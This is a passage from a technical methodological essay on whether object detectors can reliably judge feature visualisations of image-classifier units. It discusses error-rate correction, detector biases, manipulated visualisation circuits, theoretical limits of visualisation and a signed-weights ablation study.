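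More realistic images did not make the detector more reliable. A validation therefore applies only to the detector, generator and visualisation method used in it. Researchers who switch from DeePSim to a newer generator, for instance, need new human labels.

### Correcting for known error rates

If researchers know the detector's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate how many images really contain an object. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let $\pi$ be the true share of images with an object and $q$ the share that score above the threshold. With $Se$ for sensitivity and $Sp$ for specificity,

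$$q = Se \cdot \pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)$$

The first term counts objects that the detector finds and the second counts false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.70 and the specificity 0.90. Before an ablation, 52 per cent of images score above the threshold, and afterwards 22 per cent do (all invented figures). The true rates are then

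$$\frac{0.52 - 0.10}{0.60} = 0.70 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.22 - 0.10}{0.60} = 0.20$$

The detector's results show a drop of 30 percentage points, but the real drop is 50. When the error rates are the same in both conditions, the correction divides any difference by 0.60, so the uncorrected comparison shows the right direction but understates the effect.

The denominator is what Gale and colleagues call informedness. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that fires equally often with and without an object. When it is close to 0, small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the result. The formula gives a negative rate when fewer images score above the threshold than false alarms alone would predict. The formula applies only to the share of images above a threshold, not to an average objectness score.

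Correcting the rate makes it less precise, because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Treating the errors in the three inputs as independent, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\pi}) \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q) + \pi^2 \operatorname{Var}(Se) + (1 - \pi)^2 \operatorname{Var}(Sp)}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}$$

In the earlier example of 100 units, the 2,000 images were equivalent to about 190 independent ones. With a validation sample of 100 images with objects and 100 without, the margin of error is about 7 points for the uncorrected 52 per cent and about 16 points for the corrected 70 per cent. Adding unlabelled images would reduce the second margin only to a limited extent, because the small validation sample causes almost half of the variance in the corrected figure.

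The correction is useful when researchers apply the detector's error rates to images without labels, such as those from other ablation levels or other networks. It adds nothing for a condition in which people have already labelled a representative sample. In the example, people found objects in 1,200 of the 2,000 images, or 60 per cent. Correcting the detector's rate of 0.40, using its sensitivity of 0.60 and specificity of 0.90, gives the same 60 per cent.

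That step assumes the error rates are the same in both conditions. If an ablation changes the colours or textures of the images, the detector may start to miss objects that people still see, and the formula would count them as lost. Researchers can test the assumption with labels from each condition. If the rates differ, they should correct each condition with its own rates.

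## How the detector's own biases distort the result

If an ablation changes how often the detector is wrong, the scores can show a false loss or hide a real one. Detectors rely on cues such as texture and surroundings, and an ablation can alter these while leaving the object recognisable.

### When the error rates differ between conditions

Suppose that 70 per cent of a network's visualisations show a recognisable object before an ablation, and 70 per cent still do afterwards. The detector's specificity stays at 0.90, but the ablation gives the objects unusual colours and the sensitivity falls from 0.70 to 0.40 (invented figures). The shares of images that score above the threshold before and after are then

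$$0.70 \times 0.70 + 0.10 \times 0.30 = 0.52 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.40 \times 0.70 + 0.10 \times 0.30 = 0.31$$

The detection rate falls by 21 percentage points even though no objects have disappeared. Correcting the second figure with the error rates from before the ablation makes the apparent loss larger. It gives $(0.31 - 0.10)/0.60 = 0.35$, as if half the objects had disappeared. Using the error rates from after the ablation gives $0.21/0.30 = 0.70$, the true value.

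This is differential error, a difference in the detector's error rates between the conditions. More images don't help, because they only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. With subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after, $\pi$ for the true share of images with an object and $\Delta$ for a change, the difference in detection rates splits into three parts:

$$\Delta q = (Se_0 + Sp_0 - 1)\,\Delta\pi + \pi_1\,\Delta Se - (1 - \pi_1)\,\Delta Sp$$

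Only the first part depends on whether objects appear or disappear. In the example that part is zero, so the whole drop of 0.21 comes from the second part.

The third part can hide a real loss. Suppose an ablation cuts the share of images with objects from 0.70 to 0.20 but fills the rest with a texture that causes false detections, so the detector's specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.60 while its sensitivity stays at 0.70. The detection rate then drops only from 0.52 to 0.46, and a researcher might report that the ablation did almost nothing.

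In the signed-weights study, the objectness score reportedly fell after positive weights were removed. Without human labels from both conditions, we can't rule out that some of that fall occurred because the detector's errors differed between them. How likely this is depends on which cues the detector uses and whether removing the weights changed those cues.

### Images unlike the training photographs

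Detectors learn from photographs, and feature visualisations look different enough that a classifier can easily separate the two. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the images a model learned from and the images it is used on. A cue that always accompanied an object during training may be missing from a visualisation, or may appear without the object.

To create a small shift on purpose, Petsiuk and colleagues put a coloured dot on a corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in COCO, then trained YOLOv3 on the altered photographs. On photographs without dots, average precision fell by a relative 11 per cent for hydrants and 13 per cent for stop signs. Other categories were unaffected. When the researchers placed the dot well away from a hydrant, the detector detected a hydrant on empty background.

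They traced this false alarm to the dot with D-RISE, their method for finding the parts of an image that a detection depends on. D-RISE hides random parts of the image several thousand times and records how well the detector still reproduces the box. The experiment shows that a shift can cause both missed objects and false alarms. It tested only one planted cue in ordinary photographs, so it doesn't indicate how large the errors would be on feature visualisations.

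A shift away from photographs that affects the intact and ablated images equally lowers both scores. But if the ablated images are further from photographs than the intact ones, the detector misses more of their objects, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the ablation removed them.

Photographs with known objects can reveal part of this error. A researcher calculates the average strength of each wave component in the intact visualisations and in the ablated ones, then applies each set of strengths to the same COCO photographs. The positions of the waves' peaks stay unchanged, so most shapes survive. If the photographs score lower with the ablated set's strengths, the detector is sensitive to the change in frequencies itself. This test would suit the signed-weights study, where removing positive weights disrupted low frequencies. The test cannot reproduce other oddities of visualisations,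 such as repeated fragments.

### Texture

Nearly every dog in the training photographs has both the shape of a dog and the texture of fur. Either cue predicts the label, so training doesn't force a detector to depend on shape.

Cao and Johnson (2021), in *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, measured how much two detectors, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, depend on texture. They replaced the texture inside each object's outline with that of another image and left the background unchanged. They did this for all the objects in COCO's 2017 validation photographs. The probability the detectors gave to the correct class fell for objects of every size, most sharply for large ones. Faster R-CNN's probabilities fell slightly less than RetinaNet's.

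The fit of the boxes changed much less and even improved a little, perhaps because the new textures had sharper edges. A class confidence would therefore probably fall when texture changes, while an objectness score trained towards the IOU, like YOLOv7's, might fall less. Cao and Johnson did not test a detector with such an output, so this is a guess.

The object in a feature visualisation often fills the frame, which is where the detector's reliance on texture was strongest. Suppose an ablation turns a dog's fur into smooth plastic but leaves the dog clearly recognisable. The score falls, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the removed weights encoded the dog, when they encoded only its surface. The opposite mistake is possible if an ablation destroys the dog's shape but leaves enough fur to keep the score high.

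To test for the first mistake, researchers can repeat the texture replacement on the intact visualisations. People outline the objects, and software gives each one a texture taken from the ablated images of the same unit. If the score falls as far as it did after the ablation, the change in texture is enough to explain the drop. To test for the second mistake, researchers can compare the visualisations with the texture-only images described under baselines.

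### Context and co-occurring objects

Skis usually appear in photographs with people and snow. A detector that learns this can find skis that would otherwise be hard to recognise, but it may miss skis on a plain background.

Nemes and Jordan (2018), in *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories*, measured this reliance directly. For each of the 80 COCO categories, they painted every object of that category grey in the same 5,000 COCO photographs, then ran Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2 on the altered set. The table gives the percentage of a category's original average precision that remained.

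| Category to detect | Category painted grey | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | Bus | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| Bus | Car | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Snowboard | Person | 34.8% | 60.0% |
| Toothbrush | Toothbrush | 59.8% | 58.0% |
| Toothbrush | Person | 48.6% | 22.1% |
| Knife | Dining table | 76.6% | 62.7% |

For the ten categories that each detector finds most easily, such as buses, painting over other objects changed the average precision by at most about 3 per cent, except for frisbees in Faster R-CNN. For toothbrushes, by contrast, painting over people lowered the average precision more than painting over the toothbrushes themselves. Both detectors were poor at finding toothbrushes to begin with, so these large percentage changes are small in absolute terms.

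Cao and Johnson studied context by making what amounts to a feature visualisation of a detector. They picked one candidate box and changed the image to raise the detector's probability that the box contained a chosen object, such as a carrot. They put no constraint on the rest of the image, yet broccoli appeared near the carrot. In other images, beds and couches appeared below cats and dogs.

They then made 1,000 such images per category, ran the detector on them and counted the other objects it found with a confidence above 0.5. The detector found people near more than 20 per cent of beds, but rarely found beds near people. Surfboards tended to be below people, and umbrellas above them. Because they used the same detector to make the images and count the objects, the counts describe what the detector has learned, not what a person would see.

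Using D-RISE on ordinary photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues found that ski poles contributed to the detection of skis and a tap to the detection of a sink. In one photograph, a television's surroundings led the detector to label it a microwave.

Context distorts the score more for some classes than for others. For a unit that represents a breed of dog, it may hardly matter. For a ski unit, an ablation that removed the snow and left the skis could lower the score, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the removed weights represented skis. If the ablation removed the skis and left a skier's body, the highest objectness might not change, because the body also counts as an object.

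A simple test is to hide the object or its surroundings and score the image again. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) did something similar to study 512 features of a network. Each COCO photograph went through the network in full, with everything outside the objects' boxes blacked out, and with everything inside them blacked out. If $f_{jl}$ is the value of feature $l$ for photograph $j$, and $f^c_{jl}$ its value when only the context is left, the object score of the feature is

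$$s_l = \frac{\sum_j |f^c_{jl} - f_{jl}|}{\sum_j |f_{jl}|}$$

A high value means that removing the object changes the feature a great deal. Researchers can replace $f$ with a detector's score and compute the same ratio for intact and ablated images. But blacking out a rectangle makes a visualisation even less like a photograph, so the test adds a further distribution shift.

### Swapping the backgrounds

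Swapping the backgrounds of intact and ablated images avoids blank areas and separates the effect of a changed background from that of a changed object. This separation matters for the signed-weights study because Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce report that removing negative inputs mainly altered background textures.

1. Choose pairs of images made for the same unit, one intact and one ablated, in which people see an object in both.
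2. Have people outline the objects without knowing which image is which. The detector under test must not draw the outlines, because it would select the objects it finds easily.
3. Cut out the objects and fill the holes by extending the surrounding background.
4. Paste each object onto each background, at the same size and position. This gives four combinations.
5. Score all the images, average each combination within units and then across units.

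The object also has to be cut out and pasted back for the two combinations that match the original images. Otherwise only the swapped images would have seams, which can change the score.

Write $S_{IA}$ for the average score of an intact object on an ablated background, and likewise for the other three. The effects of the object and of the background are

$$E_{\text{object}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{II} - S_{AI}) + (S_{IA} - S_{AA})\big]$$

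$$E_{\text{background}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{II} - S_{IA}) + (S_{AI} - S_{AA})\big]$$

and they add up to the total fall, $S_{II} - S_{AA}$. An invented example:

| | Intact background | Ablated background |
|---|---|---|
| Intact object | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Ablated object | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The score falls by 0.30, of which the background accounts for 0.22 and the object for 0.08. The object changes the score by 0.10 on the intact background and by 0.06 on the ablated one. A large gap between these two changes would mean that the detector's response to the object depends on the background.

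Since people see an object in every pair, even the 0.08 reflects the detector's response to an object that looks different but is still recognisable, rather than the loss of the object. When an ablated image shows no object, the only possible swap is to place the intact object on the ablated background. If that combination scores as high as the intact image, the new background does not interfere with detection, and the missing object is the better explanation for the drop.

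When Nemes and Jordan painted every aeroplane grey, Faster R-CNN kept 44 per cent of its average precision for aeroplanes. It kept 58 per cent for stop signs painted the same way, probably because the grey patches still had the shape of the objects. It kept none for zebras, which had lost their stripes. To control for outlines, researchers should also paste a piece of plain background, cut to the shape of the object, and check that it scores no higher than the floor.

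### Whole objects and parts

The target networks in this kind of research are mostly classifiers, which only have to name the main object. A distinctive part, such as a dog's face, is often enough for that. A detector also has to draw a box around the whole object, so its training rewards features that cover all of it.

Li, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Pre-Training on Object Detection*, compared a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs with one trained further to detect objects in OpenImages, a collection with boxes for 500 classes. The classifier's activations concentrated on distinctive parts of objects, while the detection network's covered entire objects. The researchers then moved a blank 60-by-60-pixel square across each photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. When the square covered a critical part, such as the head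 of a dog or a camel, the probability fell to zero for the classifier but not for the detection network.

So a visualisation of a classifier's unit may show exactly what the unit responds to and still score low, as with the scattered pieces in the bell pepper images. If an ablation left a dog's eyes, ears and muzzle in the image but moved them apart, a drop in the score would reflect the changed arrangement, but the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network had lost its dog features.

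Cao and Johnson's pictures complicate this account because they suggest that a detector can respond strongly to parts alone. When Cao and Johnson raised the class probability of a large candidate box, the image filled with disconnected parts and textures. But the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues examined activations on real photographs and replaced the detector's final layers with a simple classifier, whereas Cao and Johnson optimised only the class output, not the position of the box. For a bird, optimising only the box position produced a blob with a rough body and beak, and optimising only the class produced parts without a clear structure.

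An objectness score could behave like either output, so it is safer to measure the preference than to assume it. One way is to cut the objects in the intact visualisations into quarters, shuffle the quarters and score the images again. If the score drops a lot even though all the parts are still present, the detector needs the whole object, and a similar drop after an ablation is weak evidence that the ablation removed any feature.

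### Size and position

Detectors learn from photographs, which tend to show the main subject at a recognisable size. Cao and Johnson made images for candidate boxes of five sizes, from 32 to 512 pixels on a side. Small dogs appeared with people nearby and had a clear overall shape. Medium-sized dogs had faces and legs, and the largest broke up into separate parts. This suggests that a detector uses shape and context for small objects and texture for large ones, although only the claim about texture is based on measurements.

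An ablation that replaced one large dog with three small ones could therefore change the score in two ways, neither related to how well a person recognises the dogs. The detector may be better or worse at detecting small dogs, and it may rely on different cues at that size, so that losing fur matters less and losing background matters more. Averaged over many units, a change in typical object size could be mistaken for a loss or gain of objects.

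To test this, researchers can cut out the objects from both conditions and paste them onto the same plain background at, for example, five sizes and nine positions. If the intact and ablated objects score the same at every size and position, the ablation has not changed their appearance in any way that affects the score, and the original gap must come from differences in size, position or background. If the ablated objects score lower throughout, size does not explain the gap.

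### Confident false alarms

Raising the threshold removes weak false alarms, but some false alarms have very high scores. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015) investigated why a detector had found a car in a patch of sea water. The detector was a deformable parts model, a design from before deep learning. It used histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each small block of an image and discard most other information.

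They reconstructed an image from the HOG features alone. First they learned two matching dictionaries from millions of image patches, $U$ for pieces of image and $V$ for the corresponding pieces of HOG. Given the features $\phi$ of a new patch, they looked for a small set of dictionary entries that reproduces them:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha \; \lVert V\alpha - \phi \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_1$$

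The second term keeps most entries of $\alpha$ at zero. The reconstruction is $U\alpha^*$, the same mixture made from pieces of image.

The reconstruction of the sea water looked like a car. Other high-scoring false alarms also looked like the wrong category when reconstructed, including a bus that the detector had labelled a chair and cherries it had labelled a person. In feature space, these patches were close to real examples of the wrong category. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that more training data or a better learning algorithm would probably not have prevented the errors, because the features had already lost the information that distinguishes water from a car.

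They also had about 25 people judge each reconstruction in place of the detector, using about 5,000 patches per category. People did about as well as the detector on cars, slightly better on chairs and slightly worse on people. When they saw the original chair patches, they were almost always right. However, the dictionaries came from natural images, so the method may add some natural-looking structure to any reconstruction, much as an image generator does.

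Modern detectors learn their features and keep more information than HOG does, so the sea water would probably not fool YOLOv7. A learned detector could still make a similar mistake when two images that look different to people produce similar features. HOG also amplifies faint contrast. For one photograph of a man in a dark room, the reconstruction showed a wall and a lamp post that viewers could not see in the original. A faint background pattern in a visualisation could affect a learned detector similarly.

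If the intact visualisations contain patterns that the detector mistakes for an object and an ablation removes them, the score falls and the researcher reports the loss of an object that nobody could see. The threshold cannot catch these errors, so researchers can test for them by having people label the highest-scoring images in each condition. For each of these images that people call empty, D-RISE can show which region the detection depends on. If these regions often contain the same kind of pattern, researchers can search for it in the remaining images.

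### What "independent" means

A detector trained separately from the target network may still share training images, pretrained weights or a design with it. Any of these can lead the two networks to make similar errors.

The most common link between the detector and the target network is shared training images. If those images often show dogs on lawns, both networks may learn to associate grass with dogs. A visualisation of the target network may then include grass, and the grass may raise the detector's score for a dog.

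Shared weights link a detector more closely to the network under study. Li and colleagues started training all their detection networks from ImageNet classification weights, as was usual at the time. A detector trained this way inherits features from a classifier, possibly from the network under study. The detectors in *YOLOv7* avoid this because they were trained from scratch. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors trained from scratch on a large dataset did as well as pretrained ones, given enough training, so avoiding shared weights need not reduce accuracy.

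The effect of a shared design is harder to assess. Many detectors contain a ResNet, and many studies include a ResNet among their target networks. Two ResNets with different weights might still have similar blind spots, because both shrink the image in the same way and process it in windows of the same size.

An image optimised for one network may raise a detector's score for reasons other than a visible object. Optimisation finds whatever strongly activates the target network, including patterns that mean nothing to people, such as the noise that CaffeNet classified as "bell pepper". If the detector responds to the same patterns, a high score is not evidence that people can recognise an object in the image.

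### Showing one detector's images to another

Cao and Johnson's experiments on inversion transfer come closest to answering that question. For each of 1,000 COCO photographs, they used the labelled boxes to synthesise an image in which one detector would find the same objects in the same places, then ran other detectors on that image.

Making such images takes an extra step compared with ordinary feature visualisation. No gradient passes through the threshold or non-maximal suppression, because both make yes-or-no decisions. Cao and Johnson therefore worked with the raw output $\Phi(I)$ for image $I$, before any boxes are discarded, and alternated between two updates:

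- Find the smallest change to the raw output that would leave exactly the desired boxes after the discarding step. Call the changed output $Z$.
- Adjust the image by gradient descent so that $\Phi(I)$ moves closer to $Z$, with a penalty for unnatural images.

They repeated this 1,000 times per image. The table gives each detector's average precision, in per cent, on the images made from each of the other detectors.

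| Images made from | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 91.6 | 59.4 | 55.5 | 61.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 74.6 | 94.8 | 86.1 | 75.1 |
| Mask R-CNN, boxes only | 69.4 | 86.3 | 94.3 | 69.3 |
| Mask R-CNN, boxes and outlines | 63.1 | 82.0 | 93.6 | 63.0 |
| FCOS | 56.2 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 95.3 |

Each detector did best on its own images. The next-best results were between Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which has nearly the same design but also predicts outlines. RetinaNet and FCOS both work in a single stage, without first proposing regions, but their images transferred little better to each other than to the two-stage detectors.

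Transfer was also uneven. RetinaNet reached 74.6 on images made from Faster R-CNN, while Faster R-CNN reached only 59.4 on images made from RetinaNet. To the eye, large objects in RetinaNet's images looked like collections of parts, and those in Faster R-CNN's images had clearer boundaries. Most detectors may be able to use clear boundaries.

Even the lowest figure, 52.7, is well above the 36.9 that the Faster R-CNN that Nemes and Jordan used reached on real COCO photographs. The comparison is rough because the implementations differ, but it suggests that images optimised for one detector can be easier for another detector than photographs are.

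This has two possible explanations, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. The second detector may have found real objects, since the images do contain features that people can identify, including faces, wheels and windows. Or the detectors may respond to the same patterns whether or not a person would see an object there. All four were trained on COCO and used the same type of ResNet-50 backbone. Cao and Johnson did not ask people to name the objects.

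Mask R-CNN's results make the second explanation harder to dismiss. On the images that Cao and Johnson made from its boxes alone, it scored 94.3 for boxes but only 26.8 for outlines. Images could therefore get a nearly perfect box score without containing objects with the correct outlines.

The experiment also used detectors to make the images, whereas the signed-weights study used classifiers. Researchers could adapt the experiment by making visualisations from several target networks, some of which share training images or a design with the detector. People would label a sample of the images from each network. If the detector gives more false alarms on images from the networks it resembles, it is not independent enough for the comparison.

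### Using several detectors

A result that holds for only one detector may come from a peculiarity of that detector. Running several takes little extra work once the images exist, but they should differ in architecture, training data and the classes they recognise. Three versions of YOLO trained on the same photographs would add little. A reasonable set might contain YOLOv7, a two-stage detector trained on OpenImages, and a segmentation network with classes for backgrounds.

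Researchers should report each detector's result separately, since an average would hide any disagreement. If the score drops a lot with a detector that relies heavily on texture but only a little with one that relies less on it, the ablation has probably changed textures more than shapes. Cao and Johnson found only a slight difference in how much RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN rely on texture, so that pair would be a poor choice for this comparison.

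Agreement is less informative than it seems because detectors share errors. Suppose that two detectors each give a false alarm on 10 per cent of images without objects. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1 per cent of these images. With a false-alarm rate $f$ and a correlation $r$ between the errors, the rate at which both are wrong is

$$f^2 + r f(1 - f)$$

If the correlation were 0.5, for example, both detectors would give a false alarm together 5.5 per cent of the time, so requiring them to agree would remove less than half of the false alarms.

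Nemes and Jordan's results suggest that such correlations are real. Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2 differ considerably in design, yet both depended on context for largely the same categories, including snowboards, toothbrushes, knives and baseball bats. Nemes and Jordan attribute this to the photographs rather than the detectors. If an ablation removed the people from a set of images, both detectors would probably miss more of these objects, and their agreement would make a false conclusion look well supported.

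Using detectors trained on different collections reduces this risk, but nearly all detectors learn from photographs that people took and labelled. Possibly none of them has had to recognise a dog without fur or a pepper in pieces. An ablation that produces such images could lower the sensitivity of every detector, and only human labels for images from both conditions would reveal the drop.

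## From a detected object to what the network encodes

Even if a detector agreed with people about every image, its score would only establish whether a feature visualisation shows an object. The signed-weights study claims that the network's positive weights carry objects. To infer this from the image, a researcher has to make two assumptions, both of which can be wrong: that the unit treats photographs in the same way as synthetic images, and that an object missing from the image plays no part in what the unit does.

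### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. Their feather unit with a donut as its visualisation meets this definition, and the circuit behind it takes only a few operations. Let $F$ and $D$ be the activations of the original feather and donut units, and let $E$ be the output of a small classifier, 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a constant $k$ at least as large as $F$ and $D$, the new unit's activation is

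$$A = \max(0, \; D - kE) + \max(0, \; F + kE - k)$$

For a photograph, the first term is zero and $A = F$. For a synthetic image, the second term is zero and $A = D$. The search for a visualisation uses only synthetic images, so it produces a donut. It can also produce something the network never learned. When the researchers replaced the donut unit with a filter that contained a fixed picture of the Mona Lisa, the resulting visualisation showed the Mona Lisa.

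The result depends on the classifier, a six-layer network that the researchers trained on 1,281,167 ImageNet photographs and 472,500 images saved at various stages of visualisation runs. It classified 99.49 per cent of test images correctly, including visualisations of units it had not trained on. Its accuracy was 99.19 per cent when they reused it for an adversarially robust ResNet-50.

A second method needs no classifier. Visualisations usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added a term to each unit in one layer of a ResNet-50, with a bias so negative that the term stays at zero for photographs. During the search, the activation exceeds the range for photographs and the added term dominates. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly the same visualisation, while the network's accuracy did not change. The robust ResNet-50 was slightly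 harder to manipulate because its activations for photographs and visualisations are closer together, and its accuracy fell by 0.14 percentage points.

Even a perfect detector would not prevent this, since it would correctly find the donut. A company could in principle use such a circuit to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. The second method also points to a weakness of ordinary networks. Training does not directly constrain how a unit responds at activations that no photograph produces, and the search ends up at those activations.

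### An ordinary network

To find out whether unmanipulated networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues compared how Inception-V1, an image classifier, processes photographs and visualisations of the same class. They chose ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each, and recorded the activations in every layer. For each layer they calculated the rank correlation $\rho$ between the activations for two images, then rescaled the average:

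$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ compares a visualisation with photographs of its class, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ compares photographs of one class, and $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ compares photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means that the network processes a cat visualisation as much like a cat photograph as it does another cat photograph. A value of 0 means that it processes the visualisation no more like a cat photograph than it does a photograph of another class, such as pizza.

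$s$ stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. The visualisations' coming from an unfamiliar source does not seem to be enough to explain the values near 0. When the researchers took their baselines from NINCO, a collection of photographs with no ImageNet classes, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than visualisations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. However, visualisations may be less familiar to the network than anything in NINCO.

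Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, which goes further than their measurement supports. The correlation is computed over every position in a layer, up to 802,816 values, so an image full of scattered cat faces could get a low correlation partly because the faces are in unusual places. The test also covered only one network, its output units, and the visualisation method of Olah and colleagues, which uses no image generator. Images made with a generator look more like photographs and might do better.

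The rise in the last third of the network matters most for the signed-weights study, because its main ablation removes weights between the last hidden layer and the output, where visualisations and photographs produce more similar activations. The criticism applies more to the study's results for intermediate layers.

### What the theorem rules out

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can learn from a visualisation. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that turns an image into an activation between 0 and 1. An ideal visualisation procedure finds the images with the highest and lowest activation, $x_{\max}$ and $x_{\min}$, and reports both images and both values. The user then tries to predict $f(x)$ for other images.

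Someone who ignores the visualisations and always guesses the value halfway between the extremes is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no method of predicting values from the visualisations can guarantee a smaller error. For any function $f$ and any such method, another function $f'$ has exactly the same visualisations, and at least one prediction for $f'$ is wrong by at least half the range.

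A case with one input illustrates the proof. Suppose both functions have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$. The first stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then climbs steadily to 1, while the second climbs to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. Their extremes are identical, but at $x = 0.5$ one is 0 and the other is 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

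How much the user can predict depends on what else they know about the function.

| What the user knows about the unit | What the visualisation guarantees |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is part of a trained neural network | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| It never decreases as its inputs grow, or never increases | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| It is convex (it curves only upwards) | At best, an error of a quarter of the range |
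| Its steepest slope is below a known, small limit | Some prediction is possible |
| It is a straight line in a single input | Exact prediction |

A second theorem covers the easier task of predicting only whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. The visualisations cannot guarantee success at this task either, for any of the first three rows.

These are worst-case results. The error is the largest over all possible images, so one bad prediction is enough to make it large, even for an image that no camera would produce. The theorems don't establish how often predictions fail on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often training produces them.

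### The case for visualisation

The obvious alternative to feature visualisations is to use photographs that strongly activate the network, but these cannot show whether it is responding to a bird or to the branch the bird sits on. The theorem gives no reason to prefer photographs, because it also applies to them. Two functions can agree on their top ten photographs and differ everywhere else.

People do learn something from visualisations. In experiments that Geirhos and colleagues discuss, participants who had seen a unit's visualisations did better than chance at choosing which of two photographs activated the unit more strongly. This is consistent with the theorem, because a person's guesses may happen to suit the units that training produces. But the task was easy, since the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range, and participants did even better when they saw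 strongly activating photographs instead of visualisations.

Some units may also be easier to understand than others. Geirhos and colleagues found that, across 84 units, people predicted a unit's responses better when the gradient kept a steady direction in the first steps of the search (rank correlation −0.36, $p = 0.001$). This fits the theory, in which simpler functions are more predictable. A second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, showed no relation to how well people predicted responses. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

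In the earlier test, networks trained on shuffled, recoloured or blurred photographs produced visualisations with matching defects, so visualisations evidently reflect some of what a network has learned. Geirhos and colleagues accept this and recommend using visualisations to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm those hypotheses.

The signed-weights study uses them for both. Its detector score, similarity measures and frequency analysis all describe the same synthetic images, so if those images misrepresent the network, all three will be wrong together. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than it looks.

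### When the object is missing

An ablated unit's visualisation may lack an object because the search failed to find one. A simple check needs no new images. Let $x_0$ be the intact network's visualisation, $x_1$ the one made after the ablation, and $a'$ the activation of the ablated unit. If

$$a'(x_0) > a'(x_1)$$

then the ablated unit still prefers the image with the object, and the search missed it. If the inequality points the other way, the search at least found something better than the old image, though an even better image with an object may exist.

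A unit can also contribute to recognising an object without responding to the whole of it. A channel that responds to fur helps identify dogs, but its visualisation will probably show fur and no dog. Removing that channel's weight may make the network worse at recognising dogs, even though the detector found no object in the channel's visualisations.

The information may instead be spread over many units. For example, ten channels might each respond strongly to something unrelated, such as a wheel or a leaf, and weakly to dogs. Each channel's visualisation would show the unrelated thing, so a detector would find no dogs in any of them. But an output unit that adds up the ten channels would still identify dogs well, because the weak responses to dogs accumulate while the strong responses rarely coincide.

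The signed-weights ablation has a further limit of this kind, because it removes connections to an output unit but leaves the layer before it unchanged. A photograph of a dog still produces the same activations in that layer, and a newly trained output unit could recognise the dog from them. The ablation can therefore show what the output unit uses, but not that the network has stopped representing dogs.

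### Changing the training images

In *Targeted Background Removal Creates Interpretable Feature Visualizations*, Nielsen, Grundeland and colleagues (2023) found in one small experiment that networks that recognised objects better produced less clear visualisations. If visualisations show what a network encodes, the reverse should happen. They trained four copies of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. They trained one network on the normal photographs, another on the objects against black, a third on the objects against random noise, and the last on an equal mix of normal photographs and objects against black. They then tested all four on normal photographs.

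| Training images | Accuracy on normal photographs | What the visualisations looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.81% | Mostly noise, with flecks of green for the potted plant |
| Objects on black | 83.55% | Cats' ears and eyes, an orange pot with green leaves |
| Objects on noise | 78.95% | Sharper edges, but no recognisable cat |
| Half normal, half on black | 88.84% | Clear objects with some surroundings, such as a table |

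The most accurate network had the least recognisable visualisations. A detector would probably have scored it lowest of the four, and a researcher might have concluded that it encoded the least about objects. The new training methods improved accuracy only on the training images, where all four networks scored above 99 per cent, although the paper concludes that they improved overall accuracy.

Part of the normal network's 94.81 per cent accuracy may come from backgrounds, so the figure does not measure how well the network recognises the objects themselves. Testing all four networks on objects without backgrounds would have shown whether it does. Nielsen and colleagues judged the visualisations by eye, without ratings or a metric, and call for quantitative checks.

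They attribute the clearer images to the network's focus on the object. The noise condition casts doubt on this, because it removed the background just as completely but its visualisations improved only a little. Nielsen and colleagues note that black surroundings give every object a crisp outline, while noise blurs it. The visualisations may therefore have become clearer because the training images had an artificial edge that a network could learn and a viewer could recognise. A detector might well respond to such an edge too.

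### The arithmetic behind the lost objects

In a rectified network, an output unit without positive weights can never exceed its bias $b$, so full ablation must destroy its visualisation, whatever those weights encode. Write $p(x)$ for the total that the positively weighted inputs add to the activation and $n(x)$ for the total that the negatively weighted inputs subtract:

$$a(x) = b + p(x) - n(x)$$

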